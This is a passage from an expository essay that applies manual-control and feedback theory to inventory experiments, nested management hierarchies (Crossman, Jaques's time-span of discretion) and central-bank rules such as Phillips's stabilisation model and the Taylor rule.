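McRuer's pilots offset changes in the machine's sensitivity, and had a lower crossover frequency when the machine made their delay longer. Sterman did not vary the process, but the factory players had a shorter and more constant delay than the others. Averaging the estimates by role gives an α of 0.38 for the 11 factory players and 0.22 for the other 33. This difference is in the direction the tracking model predicts, but it is a hint at most, because the factory players' values ranged from 0 to 0.80 and factories also received the most erratic orders.

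In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Diehl (1989) varied how production affected sales in an inventory task. MIT students set production over 30 periods, trying to keep inventory at zero without changing production too often. Sales varied partly at random and partly with production. Depending on the condition, making one more unit could raise or lower sales by 0.3 or 0.6 units, either immediately or two or four periods later. Diehl told the students which condition they were in.

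This link changes how much an extra unit of production adds to the inventory. If the unit also creates 0.6 units of sales, the inventory rises by only 0.4. If it reduces sales by 0.6 units, the inventory rises by 1.6. Compared with having no link, someone who adapted as a pilot does would respond to errors 2.5 times as strongly in the first case and about 0.6 times as strongly in the second.

Diehl scored each trial by dividing the lowest possible cost by the actual cost. The average score was 0.70 when production did not affect sales. When production had its strongest immediate effect on sales, the average fell to 0.44 if production raised sales and 0.56 if it lowered them. Diehl concluded that people seemed to adjust their rules too little. That is plausible, but Diehl had not yet fitted rules to the students' decisions, and only nine of the 13 students finished. The evidence was also weaker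 when production raised sales than when it lowered them.

The length of the delay made no measurable difference in this study. This is less surprising given that the delay applied only to the side effect on sales, while production still reached the inventory on time. Diehl returned to the problem with Sterman in *Effects of feedback complexity on dynamic decision making* (Sterman and Diehl, 1993), and in the version published in 1995 they reported that people understood the system less well as delays grew longer.

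### Setting interest rates without knowing it

Economists often describe a central bank with a linear rule, named after the economist John Taylor, which sets the interest rate according to inflation and the state of the economy:

i = γ₀ + γ₁ · (π − π*) + γ₂ · x

Here π is inflation, π* is the target, and x is the gap between what the economy produces and what it could produce. Engle-Warnick and Turdaliev (2005), in *An Experimental Test Of Taylor-Type Rules With Inexperienced Central Bankers*, tested whether such a rule describes people who don't know that they are running an economy. The participants saw two containers of chips and had to keep the level in one near 5.00 by typing a number each round, knowing only that a higher number tended to lower both levels. The level in that container represented inflation, and the level in the other represented output. After practising, they played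 about 50 rounds for money.

When the researchers fitted a separate linear rule to each person, the rules explained about 80 per cent of the variance in people's choices. A single rule for everybody explained less than half. The rules included the previous round's choice, because people tended to move the rate gradually. The published version, *An experimental test of Taylor-type rules with inexperienced central bankers* (Engle-Warnick and Turdaliev, 2010), notes that theorists recommend such smoothing when the system is uncertain.

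In the second of two simulated economies, past inflation affected the present over two rounds instead of one, and the best weight on inflation rose from 3.22 to 5.00. But the average weights people used were 1.07 and 1.10. The two groups' results were so similar that the researchers first thought they had made a mistake in putting the charts together.

By McRuer's standard, these people failed to adapt, but adapting would have earned them almost nothing extra. Expected earnings rose steeply until the weight on inflation reached 1 and were nearly flat above that. In the first economy, the average rule earned $20.93 and the best possible rule $21.50. To find out whether people can adapt this kind of gain, an experimenter would need two economies in which using the wrong gain greatly reduces earnings.

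The 80 per cent figure also leaves out 24 of the 138 participants, who had lost control of inflation. In their first 25 rounds, these people gave inflation an average weight of 0.30 in the first economy and close to zero in the second. The researchers had also made the task easier after pilot sessions in which inflation did not tend to return to normal by itself and few people could control it. The linear rule therefore fits novices well in an economy that is easy enough for most of them to control.

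### Individuals and committees

Alan Blinder came away from his time as vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve believing that committees are slow. Blinder and Morgan (2000), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, tested this with 20 groups of five Princeton students. Each student ran a simulated economy alone and then with the group. At a random point in the first ten quarters, a change in government spending began to push unemployment and inflation off target. The students did not know when spending would change or in which direction, and had to respond by raising or lowering the interest rate.

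Groups changed the rate an average of 2.30 quarters after the shock and individuals 2.45, a difference that could be due to chance. Groups also kept the economy closer to target. Requiring a unanimous decision instead of a majority made practically no difference. In a second task, the students drew coloured balls from an urn whose contents had changed, and had to name the new majority colour. Groups were right 89 per cent of the time and individuals 84 per cent, again with no significant difference in how many draws they needed.

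In *Leadership in Groups*, Blinder and Morgan (2008) repeated the economic task with 252 students at Berkeley and got similar results. Groups of eight did barely better than groups of four, and appointing a leader didn't help.

These lags are measured in data received, not minutes. Blinder and Morgan did not time the discussions, but they were quite certain that groups took more time than individuals in the urn task. A central bank that receives new figures every month or quarter loses little by talking for an afternoon, but a committee overseeing something that changes every few seconds would lose a great deal, and nothing in these experiments suggests otherwise.

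The lag measures how much evidence people want before they decide that something has changed, as in Gai and Curry's model of failure detection. It is not an effective delay of the kind in the crossover model. In 15 per cent of the games, the students moved the rate before the shock had happened, which would make the delay negative. Blinder and Morgan also discouraged continuous correction. Students in trial runs had changed the rate almost every quarter, so the experimenters charged them for each change in order to have a lag to measure.

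A committee may not decide the way any one member would. The published version of *Are two heads better than one?* reports that assuming the group follows its average, median or best player does not explain the results. An analyst could still fit a rule to a committee's decisions, but couldn't predict that rule from how its members decide individually.

### Errors that a gain does not describe

Some people who manage stocks badly do not understand how a stock behaves. In 2009 Matthew Cronin, Cleotilde Gonzalez and Sterman published experiments in which well-educated adults looked at a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute. Nearly everyone could say when the most people had entered, but fewer than half could say when the most people were in the store.

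The store keeps filling as long as more people enter than leave. If arrivals have fallen from 30 a minute to 20 and departures are at 15, the crowd is still growing. Many participants chose the moment when arrivals, or the difference between arrivals and departures, were highest as the time when the store was fullest. Clearer graphs and extra incentives did little to help.

People who track a dot handle the same kind of accumulation easily, because they can see where the dot is and need not calculate it. People can also control a system without being able to reason about it. Buchner (1995), in *Basic Topics and Approaches to the Study of Complex Problem Solving*, describes a study by the psychologist Donald Broadbent in which people managed a simulated city's transport by setting parking fees and the time between buses. They controlled it satisfactorily but could not answer questions about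 how it worked. A rule fitted to someone's decisions therefore measures only how well they control the system.

The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer studied delay in a simulation where fires keep changing while the player decides what to do. The player acts as a fire chief, watching a map on which fires break out unpredictably and sending units to fight them. When the units' reports arrived late, the fires burned more ground. Players could have compensated by letting the units act on their own judgement, since the units could see the fire's current state, but they did not delegate more when reports were late.

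Late reports matter more here than in a warehouse because the fire is growing. If a fire spreads outwards at a steady speed, its area increases with the square of time. When the fire is four minutes old and the report is two minutes late, the reported area is a quarter of the real one. A chief who sent units in proportion to the reported area would nearly always send too few, and raising the gain to correct for this would send too many once the fire began to shrink. A good chief has to forecast how the fire will change, and also choose which fire to leave burning.

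The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and colleagues used a task much less like tracking. Participants governed Lohhausen, a simulated town of more than 2,000 interconnected variables, for eight two-hour sessions. They had to ask the experimenter for any information they wanted, and were told only to make sure that the town prospered. As with Rasmussen's knowledge-based behaviour, each participant had to decide what the goal meant before there was any error to correct, so participants with different priorities would have had different errors in the same town.

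Participants who did badly seemed unable to grasp exponential growth, and traced single chains of cause and effect when many causes interacted. These descriptions are suggestive, but Buchner points out that nobody knows the formal properties of such large simulations, so it is hard to say how well anyone could have done. Some apparent causes of success are also doubtful. Self-confidence, for example, was associated with good results in Lohhausen, but the researchers measured it after the sessions, when participants already knew how they had done.

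Smaller simulations provide firmer evidence against modelling a person's behavior as a response to the process alone. Jens Beckmann gave people the same set of linear equations under two descriptions. Some people saw a machine with three dials and three gauges, while others saw a cherry tree and adjusted its water, light and warmth to see the effect on its cherries, leaves and insects. People learned how the machine worked but learned nothing about the tree, presumably because they relied on what they already believed about trees. In another experiment, people controlled a simulated epidemic better when they thought it was smallpox than when they thought it was influenza. The crossover model would not predict these differences, because it considers only the dynamics of the controlled element, and in each experiment those were the same under both descriptions.

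### The four tests

Most beer players pass the test of whether correction follows error, since they ordered more when their stock fell short. Four of the 44 fail, because their estimated α was zero. For one of them, a wholesaler, the rule still explained 87 per cent of the variance. This player had apparently ordered whatever they expected their customer to order, so the fit came entirely from the forecast and not from feedback. The successful participants in Engle-Warnick and Turdaliev's study pass more clearly, because random shocks that no one could have predicted kept disturbing inflation.

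Hardly anyone has tested whether the rules are stable by fitting them to one part of a game and predicting the rest. A beer game provides only about 36 orders for estimating four parameters, which leaves few for such a test. Sterman did simulate whole games with the fitted rules in place of the players. The simulated costs were about right on average but explained only 40 per cent of the variation in the real costs. The players were also beginners. People who play repeatedly improve, partly by planning further ahead, so weights estimated from a first game may not describe an experienced manager.

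None of these experiments shows that people adapt their gain as pilots do. The factory players' higher α is weak evidence that they do, Diehl's scores are weak evidence that they don't, and people in the two interest-rate economies had too little reason to change their gain.

The remnant is large. A rule that explains 71 per cent of the variance in orders leaves a remnant about 54 per cent of the size of the variation, by the root-mean-square measure that Hall used for pilots. For the interest-rate rules the figure is about 45 per cent. Both are far above Hall's 5 per cent limit and closer to the 60 per cent for the left-or-right operator. Some of the remnant is inconsistency. When Sterman replaced the players with their own rules, costs fell by about 5 per cent, because the rules, unlike the players, did not vary from week to week.

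Some researchers have fitted rival rules to the same orders. Dogan and Sterman tried more elaborate rules on the constant-demand games, and *Unraveling Behavioral Ordering* estimates three ordering models from a single laboratory experiment to separate sensible increases in orders from overreaction. The distinction matters when estimating a gain, because a wholesaler whose customer has doubled their orders has good reason to order more, and a model that leaves out the forecast would count that increase as an aggressive response to a shortage.

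## Managers as nested control loops

The four players in the beer game formed a supply chain, and each corrected only their own stock. Most firms also have a hierarchy. A manager sets a target for a supervisor, who sets targets for the operators, and each of them checks the results from time to time. Engineers often build machines the same way and call the arrangement nested loops, because each inner controller gets its set point from a slower controller above it.

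In a bottling plant, for example, the plant manager compares the warehouse stock with its target once a month and sets a daily output. The shift supervisor compares each day's output with that figure and changes the staffing. An automatic controller corrects the speed of each filling machine many times a second. If a worn belt slows a machine, the controller restores its speed before anyone notices. If the machine breaks down on Tuesday, the supervisor makes up the lost bottles with overtime by Thursday. The manager may see neither event in the monthly figures.

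The plant can therefore control things that change much faster than its manager can follow, but only if the lower levels can handle fast disturbances without approval from above. If the supervisor needs the manager's approval for overtime, the response to the breakdown has to wait for the manager, and the manager's delay becomes part of the supervisor's loop. The same is true of any delegation, including delegation to AI agents.

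### How far apart the levels should be

A manager can also spoil the arrangement by changing the targets too quickly. Suppose the supervisor moves the actual output y towards the set point s at a rate k₁, while the manager adjusts the set point at a rate k₂ whenever the output differs from the desired value r:

dy/dt = k₁ · (s − y) and ds/dt = k₂ · (r − y)

If the firm suddenly needs more output, the output rises to the new level without overshooting only when the supervisor's rate, k₁, is at least four times the manager's, k₂. If the supervisor is twice as fast as the manager, the output overshoots by 4 per cent of the change. If they are equally fast, it overshoots by 16 per cent, and if the manager is four times as fast as the supervisor, by 44 per cent. The overshoot occurs because the manager keeps raising the set point while the supervisor is still responding to the last increase, much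 as the beer players ordered again before their beer had arrived. These equations contain no delays, so if reports arrived late, the supervisor would have to be more than four times as fast as the manager to prevent overshoot.

### Crossman's model of management

Ted Crossman, who had studied how beginners overheat a water bath, later tried to apply manual control theory to management. Tustin had already modelled gunners and then national economies, but Crossman was interested in the people who run factories. *Measurement of Responsibility* (Laner, Crossman and Baker, 1969) outlines a model in which each level of an organisation is a loop that responds to errors, nested inside the loop above. The gain and lag of each loop depend on the organisation's objectives and on how long its members work without correction.

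Two years later, Crossman developed the idea further in a conference paper, *Manual control models of industrial management* (1971). He expected the theory to apply because most industrial control systems still relied on operators and managers to make decisions while the process was running. Applying it was difficult because a pilot in a tracking experiment gives full attention to one loop, whereas a factory has many loops on several levels, and each manager divides their time among them.

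Crossman therefore built his model from modules, some of them new to manual control theory, and used it to analyse an industrial process. In this analysis, a manager checks the process at intervals rather than correcting errors continuously. At each check, the manager runs a model of the process in "fast time", working out in a few minutes what it will do over the coming days or weeks. The manager then chooses an action based on that prediction and turns to something else until the next check. How often the manager needs to check depends on how quickly the plant can change.

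According to Crossman, higher levels work in slower frequency bands because each level combines the information it receives from below. Averaging over time weakens fast changes more than slow ones. A manager who sees only monthly averages cannot see a swing that repeats every month, because its highs and lows cancel out. A swing that repeats every two months appears at about 64 per cent of its real size, and a yearly one at 99 per cent. With the fast changes gone, the manager has less reason to check the figures often.

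If ten departments have similar but independent fluctuations, their total fluctuates less in proportion to its size, but just as quickly. A director who receives daily totals for the whole firm could in principle follow daily changes. The slowness of higher levels therefore depends partly on how the firm compiles its reports, and better information systems could change it.

### Time-span of discretion

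Crossman assigned times to the levels using a measure that the psychoanalyst Elliott Jaques had developed as a consultant to Glacier Metals, a British engineering firm. Jaques wanted a fair basis for pay. He argued that the main burden of a job is using one's own judgement, and that its level can be measured by the longest time a manager lets someone use that judgement before slightly substandard work would come to light. He called this the time-span of discretion. In the data Crossman used, it ranged from one hour to ten years.

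In one of Jaques's examples, a supervisor expects at least 30 invoices a day from a clerk. If the clerk slows to 28 or 29, the backlog after two weeks is 10 to 20 invoices, which the supervisor might just notice. The supervisor may need another week or two to be sure enough to say something, so the time-span is about four weeks.

The four-week time-span applies to an error that is only just unacceptable. A supervisor would discover much sooner that a clerk had stopped work altogether. Small errors also take longer to notice in Gai and Curry's model of failure detection. The effective delay in the crossover model is the same for large and small errors, so those four weeks are not an equivalent delay in the supervisor's loop.

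Crossman considered two rules for spacing the levels. At each step up the hierarchy, one rule halves the bandwidth and the other, which he preferred, doubles the planning horizon. The two rules produce the same series of times if every manager's horizon is the same multiple of the reciprocal of their bandwidth. In the equations above, a factor of two is enough to keep the overshoot small, at 4 per cent for two levels and 8 per cent for three.

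Finding a manager's bandwidth requires observing how they respond to disturbances of different speeds, while an interviewer can find their planning horizon by asking how far ahead they plan. The planning horizon is also meaningful for a manager who acts on forecasts and may prevent errors before they appear. But a long horizon does not imply a low bandwidth. A director planning a factory for the next decade may also decide within an hour how to respond to a fire.

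Jaques's later scheme fits doubling fairly well at its upper end but not at all at the bottom. *Application of Time Span Boundaries and Managerial Strata to Military Organizations* (Worth and Brooks, 1983) lists seven levels, with boundaries at three months and at 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 years. Each boundary after one year is two or two and a half times the one before. But with 2,000 working hours in a year, the lowest level covers nine of the about 14 doublings between one hour and ten years.

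### How often a manager has to look

Crossman used a level's bandwidth to calculate how often its manager should look at the process. He applied the sampling theorem from communications engineering. If a signal contains nothing faster than f cycles per unit of time, samples taken at intervals of up to 1/(2f) are enough to reconstruct it. In radians, where ω = 2πf, the longest interval is π/ω.

Crossman gave the interval between looks as twice the reciprocal of the bandwidth. This is safe if the bandwidth is in radians, because 2/ω is somewhat shorter than the sampling theorem's limit of π/ω. If the bandwidth is in cycles, 2/f is four times too long. Suppose the fastest change that matters repeats once a month. Under the theorem, a manager must look at least every 15 days. Crossman's formula gives an interval of about 10 days in radians, but two months in cycles. A manager who looked every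 two months would find the process at the same point in its cycle each time and conclude that nothing was changing.

Checking too rarely can also make false patterns appear. If sales rise and fall every five weeks and the manager checks a single day's figure every four weeks, the figures will appear to follow a slow cycle of 20 weeks. The manager might then plan for a season that doesn't exist. Using a four-week average instead reduces this problem because it removes most of the five-week swing.

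Even a correct sampling interval is only a minimum requirement. The theorem concerns reconstructing a signal from all its samples, including later ones, but a manager has to act before those arrive. Sampling also adds delay, because a problem that arises between checks goes unnoticed until the next one, on average half an interval later.

Managers may not sample at regular intervals. Laner and colleagues tested Jaques's method in factories around San Francisco and found that managers rarely discovered small lapses by checking. The managers usually heard about them from someone else, for example when customers complained or another department was held up. Such warnings can arrive at any time, so a manager who gets them can check less often than the theorem requires, but then depends on other people to notice problems and decide to mention them.

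Crossman called his interpretations speculative. He acknowledged that data on human control at such low frequencies were lacking and that managers seemed to rely more on feedforward than pilots did. His paper gives a reason to expect higher levels to work more slowly, but it does not show that a manager and a factory together follow the crossover model.

### What later research found about time-span

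Laner and colleagues found that time-span measurements were accurate to within about 20 per cent at best, and that different interviewers often disagreed by more than that, especially about shop-floor jobs. Jaques's revised method relied entirely on a person's single longest task, which an interviewer could easily miss. One plant manager in Jaques's handbook had projects lasting up to five years, but in the researchers' experience nothing involved in running a plant had a time-span of more than a year and a half. An interviewer who overlooked the long projects would have measured the manager's time-span as 70 per cent too low.

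The plant manager works on several time scales, so even an accurate measure of the longest one would be little help in modelling how quickly they respond when production falls. The managers in the study did not think of the work they gave to subordinates as separate tasks with deadlines, but more as a continuous flow in which they occasionally had to intervene.

In a small pilot study, Worth and Brooks interviewed US Army and Coast Guard commanders at three levels. The commanders' time-spans broadly fitted Jaques's scheme but were shorter than expected, which Worth and Brooks attributed to training under combat-like conditions. If they were right, a person's time-span depends on how fast their surroundings change as well as on their rank. A control engineer would predict this, but a pilot study cannot establish it.

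In *Transformational Leadership across Hierarchical Levels in UK Manufacturing Organizations*, Edwards and Gill collected time-spans from 253 managers in 38 firms, and none was above five years. This doesn't contradict Jaques, because he expected longer spans mainly in large corporations and these firms averaged 285 employees. The managers also estimated their own time-spans, whereas Jaques wanted the answer from their superiors.

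The most useful review is *Differences in Managerial Jobs at the Bottom, Middle, and Top*, by Kaiser, Craig and colleagues (2011). They conclude that the evidence supports three distinct levels of management rather than seven. They still find it reasonable to think that jobs with a longer wait between action and consequence are more demanding. But they warn that the published figures on time horizons may no longer apply, because most of the research dates from before 1990.

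Craddock (2014), a supporter of Jaques, argues in *Requisite Organization Annotated Bibliography* that Western academics rejected the theory too early, in 1969, and that later research overwhelmingly supports it. He adds that one claimed refutation was withdrawn by its author in 1973. Much of the supporting evidence is about pay. Richardson, in *Fair Pay and Work*, reported that people's time-spans at the Honeywell Corporation were directly related to the pay they considered fair. Carraher and Chait (1999), in *Level of work and felt fair pay*, found that among 152 public employees, the amount of work in Jaques's sense predicted actual pay. These results may help to justify a salary scale, but they have no bearing on whether each level of a firm has half the bandwidth of the one below.

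### Fast reflexes and slow plans

Control theorists have since worked out more exactly why levels that work at different speeds are useful. *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures* (Nakahira, Liu et al., 2019) begins with a mountain biker on a winding, bumpy trail. The rider can see the bends ahead but feels a bump only when the wheel hits it. Reflexes deal with the bumps quickly and roughly, while the visual system plans the route slowly and accurately.

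Their model of a single loop is similar to the stock in a warehouse. The rider's distance from the middle of the trail changes at each time step by the disturbance plus the correction. No controller can guarantee that the worst error, as a multiple of the largest disturbance, will be smaller than

max(0, T) + 1/(2^R − 1)

T is the delay in time steps after subtracting any advance warning, and R is the data rate, the number of bits the controller can use per step. One term is the error due to delay, and the other is the error due to coarseness. With a delay of two steps, going from one bit to five reduces the bound from 3 to 2.03, because the delay remains. With enough warning to cancel the delay, the same change reduces it from 1 to 0.03.

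A nerve of a given thickness can contain a few thick fibres, which carry signals faster, or many thin ones, which carry more information. Suppose that this trade-off lets a loop gain one bit per step for every step of delay it accepts. Suppose also that the bumps and bends are equally large, there are no other delays, and the rider can see more than six steps ahead. The table gives the resulting bounds.

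| Delay and data rate | Error from bumps | Error from bends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both loops: 1 step, 1 bit | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Both loops: 2 steps, 2 bits | 2.33 | 0.33 | 2.67 |
| Both loops: 6 steps, 6 bits | 6.02 | 0.02 | 6.03 |
| Reflex: 1 step, 1 bit; planner: 6 steps, 6 bits | 2.00 | 0.02 | 2.02 |

Neither loop is both fast and accurate, but together they do better than two identical loops. The planner's slowness does no harm as long as it has enough warning. The anatomy of the eye is roughly consistent with this theory. The nerve that helps keep vision steady when the head moves has about 20,000 thick fibres, and the eyes respond in about 10 milliseconds. The optic nerve has about a million much thinner fibres, and visual feedback takes about 100 milliseconds.

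To test whether the errors add up in this way, the researchers had four people follow a winding trail on a screen with a steering wheel. In one condition a motor jolted the wheel for half a second at a time, in another the trail turned left and right at unpredictable intervals, and in a third both happened. The error in the combined condition correlated at 0.57 with the sum of the errors in the other two and did not differ significantly from that sum.

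This is modest support, because a correlation of 0.57 accounts for about a third of the variation and a test with four participants could easily miss a real difference. In a second experiment, the researchers delayed the effect of the wheel, made its steps coarser, or did both, and the errors were again approximately additive.

Nakahira and colleagues suggest that the same principle applies to the immune system, power grids and human decision-making, but they tested it only in steering. A firm may face a similar trade-off, since a detailed report takes longer to prepare than a simple warning. But nobody has measured how much accuracy a company gains from each extra day of delay, so the table can't be used to design one. The table does suggest that a slow head office is harmless when the matters it decides give enough warning and other people can deal with the rest.

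### When layering fails

A fast lower level doesn't help if it has the wrong target. Suppose a manager wants reliable machines but judges the maintenance supervisor by monthly spending. The supervisor keeps spending on target by postponing repairs. The better the supervisor is at this, the sooner the machines break down, though the accounts look excellent until then. The crew at Three Mile Island had a similar problem with the pressurizer level.

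The person at the lower level is often the first to see that a target is wrong, so it helps if they can say so. *Scaffolding layered control architectures through constraint closure*, a paper on the evolution of the brain, distinguishes a strict hierarchy, where commands only go down, from layered control, where each level can constrain the other. A firm where supervisors can object to their targets is closer to layered control.

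Filtering reports can also make a manager's loop unreliable. Some filtering is necessary, since a manager who received all the readings would have no time to act on them. But a supervisor who reports only half of each shortfall halves the manager's gain. The manager may learn to compensate by responding twice as strongly. If an honest supervisor then takes over, the manager will overreact until they realise what has changed. If a supervisor hides small problems altogether, the manager sees no error to correct until the problems are large.

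One remedy is a second source of information. *A Multilevel Systems Model of Leadership*, by Kinicki, Jacobson and colleagues, uses control theory to describe how senior leaders influence the levels below them, and includes a communication channel that bypasses the usual chain. The customer complaints that alerted managers in San Francisco served a similar purpose. But a manager who also uses such a channel to give orders may end up correcting the same errors as the supervisor.

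Levels that work at similar speeds interfere with each other. If output falls by 100 bottles a day and the supervisor and manager each arrange for 100 more, the plant will produce 100 too many. A disturbance at a lower level can also affect the level above. Nakahira and colleagues tested people sitting still in a chair, but they point out that on a real trail the bumps shake the rider's head and make the bends harder to see. The errors from bumps and bends may then no longer simply add.

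Something similar happens when emergencies take up a manager's planning time, or when superiors interrupt too often. The commanders whom Worth and Brooks interviewed had to meet demands from several levels above them. These demands tended to push them into a "survival" mode in which they stopped looking ahead.

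## Governments and central banks as feedback controllers

Engineers and economists have described governments as controllers that correct errors. One of the first to do so, Arnold Tustin, had already measured how gunners aim. But unlike a plant manager, who gets targets from a head office, the members of a government have to choose their own, and they often disagree.

### From gun turrets to the Treasury

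Curzon's (1994) obituary describes Tustin's wartime work on power-driven and stabilised guns for tanks and ships. Tustin found that the speed at which operators moved the control handle depended roughly on the aiming error and how fast it was changing, after a short delay. In 1953 he published *The Mechanism of Economic Systems*, which used feedback loops to explain Keynes's economics.

Tustin had measured gunners but not officials. His economic equations describe how income, spending and investment affect one another. In 1971 Ted Crossman pointed out that they omitted the human control at the Treasury, the part of the system that corresponds to the gunner.

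The economist Bill Phillips, who had trained as an electrical engineer, reviewed Tustin's book and saw "certain formal similarities" between stabilising an economy and designing an automatic controller (reprinted in Leeson, 2000, as *Arnold Tustin's The Mechanism of Economic Systems*). Phillips had already built a hydraulic machine in which flows of water represented flows of money. According to *If Bill Phillips were Governor* (Scobie, 2020), he meant it mainly for teaching.

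Phillips's 1954 paper, reprinted by Leeson as *Stabilisation policy in a closed economy*, is closer to control engineering. Economists usually compared the economy before a policy with its final state afterwards. Phillips warned that a policy with a satisfactory final state might cause swings along the way, or even make a stable economy unstable. He considered three ways for a government to respond to y, the gap between actual and desired output:

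g = −(kp · y + ki · ∫y dt + kd · dy/dt)

Here g is the extra government spending. The proportional term (gain kp) responds to the present gap, the integral term (gain ki) to the gap added up over time, and the derivative term (gain kd) to how fast the gap is changing.

Suppose people spend three quarters of any change in their income, firms adjust production with a lag of three months, and the government adjusts its spending with a lag of six months. If private demand falls permanently by £1 billion a year and the government does nothing, output falls by £4 billion. A proportional policy that adds 50p of spending for each pound of lost output reduces the loss to £1.33 billion. The policy can't remove the loss entirely, because the extra spending would stop if output fully recovered.

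An integral policy can close the gap completely, since the government keeps raising its spending until the gap is gone. But if the government relies on this policy alone, and each year raises its spending by more than 75p for every pound of the gap, output swings more and more widely, about once every four and a half years, even though the economy would have settled down if left alone. Adding the proportional policy raises the limit from 75p to £2.25. A derivative policy also damps the swings, but it exaggerates any errors in the data, which is one reason most later rules for interest rates omit it.

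Phillips assumed the lags in his model and did not measure how officials respond. Later economists have at least used records of real decisions. Shepherd, Munoz Torres and Saridakis, in *Monetary Policy Rules with PID Control Features*, fitted equations of this type to interest rates in Britain, the United States and the European Union.

### Deutsch's four quantities

The political scientist Karl Deutsch applied the vocabulary to government as a whole in *The Nerves of Government* (1963). Powell (1985), in *An Analysis of Congressional Process based on the Work of Karl W. Deutsch*, quotes his definitions. The load is how far and how fast the target moves. The lag is the time between receiving information about the target and acting. The gain is how much behaviour changes with each correction. The lead is how far ahead the government can accurately predict the target's position.

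Deutsch argued that a government is more likely to reach its goal when load and lag are small and lead is large. Stronger corrections (more gain) help only up to a point. If a city needs 10,000 more homes every year (the load) and its government always builds for the demand of three years ago (the lag), the city will be 30,000 homes short. A forecast accurate two years ahead (the lead) would reduce the shortage to 10,000.

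This example works because homes are easy to count. Deutsch thought analysts could "in principle" measure the four quantities for governments in general, and he asked good questions about them, such as how much delay wider consultation causes. But he did not measure a government's response to a series of disturbances. Powell diagrammed a model of the US Congress with dozens of variables, including the "death of memory" and the capacity to innovate, but put off assigning numbers to them. Deutsch was therefore borrowing the language of control, and his claims about load and lag depend only on the general constraints on late correction.

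### The Taylor rule

Central banks offer a better test, because they publish the rate they set and economists can compare it with the data. The idea also comes from Phillips. According to Scobie, the economist John Taylor worked on Phillips's stabilisation model in his undergraduate thesis, and Asso, Kahn and Leeson (2007) count Phillips among the main forerunners of the Taylor rule. The same kind of linear rule also described the behaviour of the laboratory central bankers.

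Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, proposed that a representative rule for the US Federal Reserve would be:

i = 2 + π + 0.5 · (π − 2) + 0.5 · y

Here π is inflation over the past year, and y is the percentage by which output exceeds its trend. The first 2 is the normal interest rate after subtracting inflation, and the second 2 is the inflation target. If inflation is 3 per cent and output is 1 per cent below trend, the rule gives an interest rate of 2 + 3 + 0.5 − 0.5, or 5 per cent. If inflation rises to 4 per cent, the rule gives 6.5 per cent.

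The interest rate rises by one and a half points for each extra point of inflation. A rise of less than one point would make the feedback act in the wrong direction, because that inflation takes a full point off lenders' real annual return. If the rate rose by only 0.8 points, for example, borrowing would become cheaper in real terms, which would encourage spending just when the bank wanted to restrain it.

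Taylor chose round numbers for his rule and did not fit them to the Fed's decisions, yet the rule followed the actual interest rate closely from 1987 to 1992. The main exception was in 1987, when the Fed cut rates after the stock market crash. He did not want officials to apply the formula mechanically, since they also had to judge whether a rise in prices was temporary and how much the economy could produce.

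### What the officials knew at the time

Taylor's comparison covers only 24 quarters and uses figures the Fed did not have when it made its decisions. Orphanides (1997), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, recalculated the rule from forecasts that staff prepared before Fed meetings. The recommended rates differed considerably from those based on revised data. Revisions within a year typically changed the recommendation for a quarter by more than the Fed changed its rate from one quarter to the next.

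Orphanides also found that rules based on forecasts of inflation and output described the Fed's decisions better than rules based on current or past values. This difference was largely invisible in the revised data. The Fed apparently acted partly by feedforward, responding to errors it expected, but an analyst using the revised data would have mistaken this for a response to errors it had already seen.

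The same difficulty affects the best-known claim about a change in the Fed's gain. According to *The Taylor Rule*, a commentary on Taylor's work, he argued that the Fed raised interest rates by less than one point for each point of inflation before 1979, and by more than one point afterwards. On this account, the Fed made the inflation of the 1970s worse by responding too weakly. In *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, Orphanides (2000) found that the Taylor rule, applied to the data published at the time, would have produced interest rates close to those the Fed actually set.

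If officials believe that output is 8 per cent below its potential when it is really 2 per cent below, the rule gives an interest rate 3 percentage points too low. The policy can therefore be wrong even if the weights are correct, much as the Three Mile Island crew controlled the level shown on a misleading gauge. Wrong weights and wrong estimates have different remedies, but an analyst cannot distinguish between them using a regression on revised data.

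### How closely the Fed follows a rule

In 2026 the gap between the interest rate implied by the original Taylor rule and the Fed's target widened. The *Monetary Rules Report*, which the Sound Money Project compiles to encourage the use of such rules, put the implied rate at 3.94 per cent in its January issue (2026) and 6.01 per cent in its July issue (2026), although a modified Taylor rule gave only 4.24 per cent in July. The Fed kept its target between 3.5 and 3.75 per cent throughout this period.

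The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) acknowledged that inflation was above the 2 per cent goal and attributed part of it to supply. When oil or another input becomes scarce, prices rise and output tends to fall. The Daily Economy's *Supply Shocks Plus Inflation Bind the Fed's Hands* explains that this threatens both of the Fed's goals, so a higher interest rate would help with one and hurt the other. The Fed may have held the rate steady because it expected the price rise to pass, not because it failed to notice the error. Half a year is too short to show whether the Fed had changed its rule.

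Central banks also change interest rates gradually, and the basic formula has no term for this. The Philadelphia Fed's *Monetary Policy Benchmarks* (2026) makes the same point about two versions of Taylor's rule. Economists usually account for gradual changes by adding the previous interest rate to the equation. For example, if the bank closes a fifth of the gap to its desired rate each quarter, and the desired rate rises by one point, the actual rate rises by 0.20 points in the first quarter and 0.16 in the second.

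The extra term makes the fit look better than it is. An interest rate usually stays close to its value in the previous quarter, so an equation that includes that value will predict the *level* well even if it poorly predicts when the bank will act. Crawley, Goodwin and colleagues (2026), in *Double Inertia, Taylor Rules, and Monetary Policy Gradualism*, therefore examined the *changes*. A rule in which the bank also gradually adjusts the pace of its changes explained more than twice as much of their variation as the standard gradual rule, so the standard rule explained less than half. By Hall's measure for pilots, the standard rule's remnant is at least 70 per cent of the size of the changes, compared with Hall's limit of 5 per cent.

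The other three tests give mixed results. The Fed does respond to inflation and output, but forecasts account for some of the response, and in 1987 the Fed reacted to a shock that the rule did not include. Whether the relation has been stable depends on how one interprets the 1970s. There is also little sign that the gain adapts to the economy as a pilot's adapts to an aircraft. The change Taylor described came with a new Fed chairman, Paul Volcker, who was determined to reduce inflation, not with a change in how strongly interest rates affect prices.

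Central banks that stay closer to a rule may still do better. *Historical Performance of Rule-Like Monetary Policy* (2023) compares actual interest rates in nine countries with the rates implied by rules, using the data available at the time. More rule-like policy was associated with greater stability, especially of inflation. Rules are easier to follow when nothing unusual is happening, so stability could have made policy more rule-like. The timing suggests that policy changed first, but this does not rule out a third cause of both.

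### An economy that anticipates its controller

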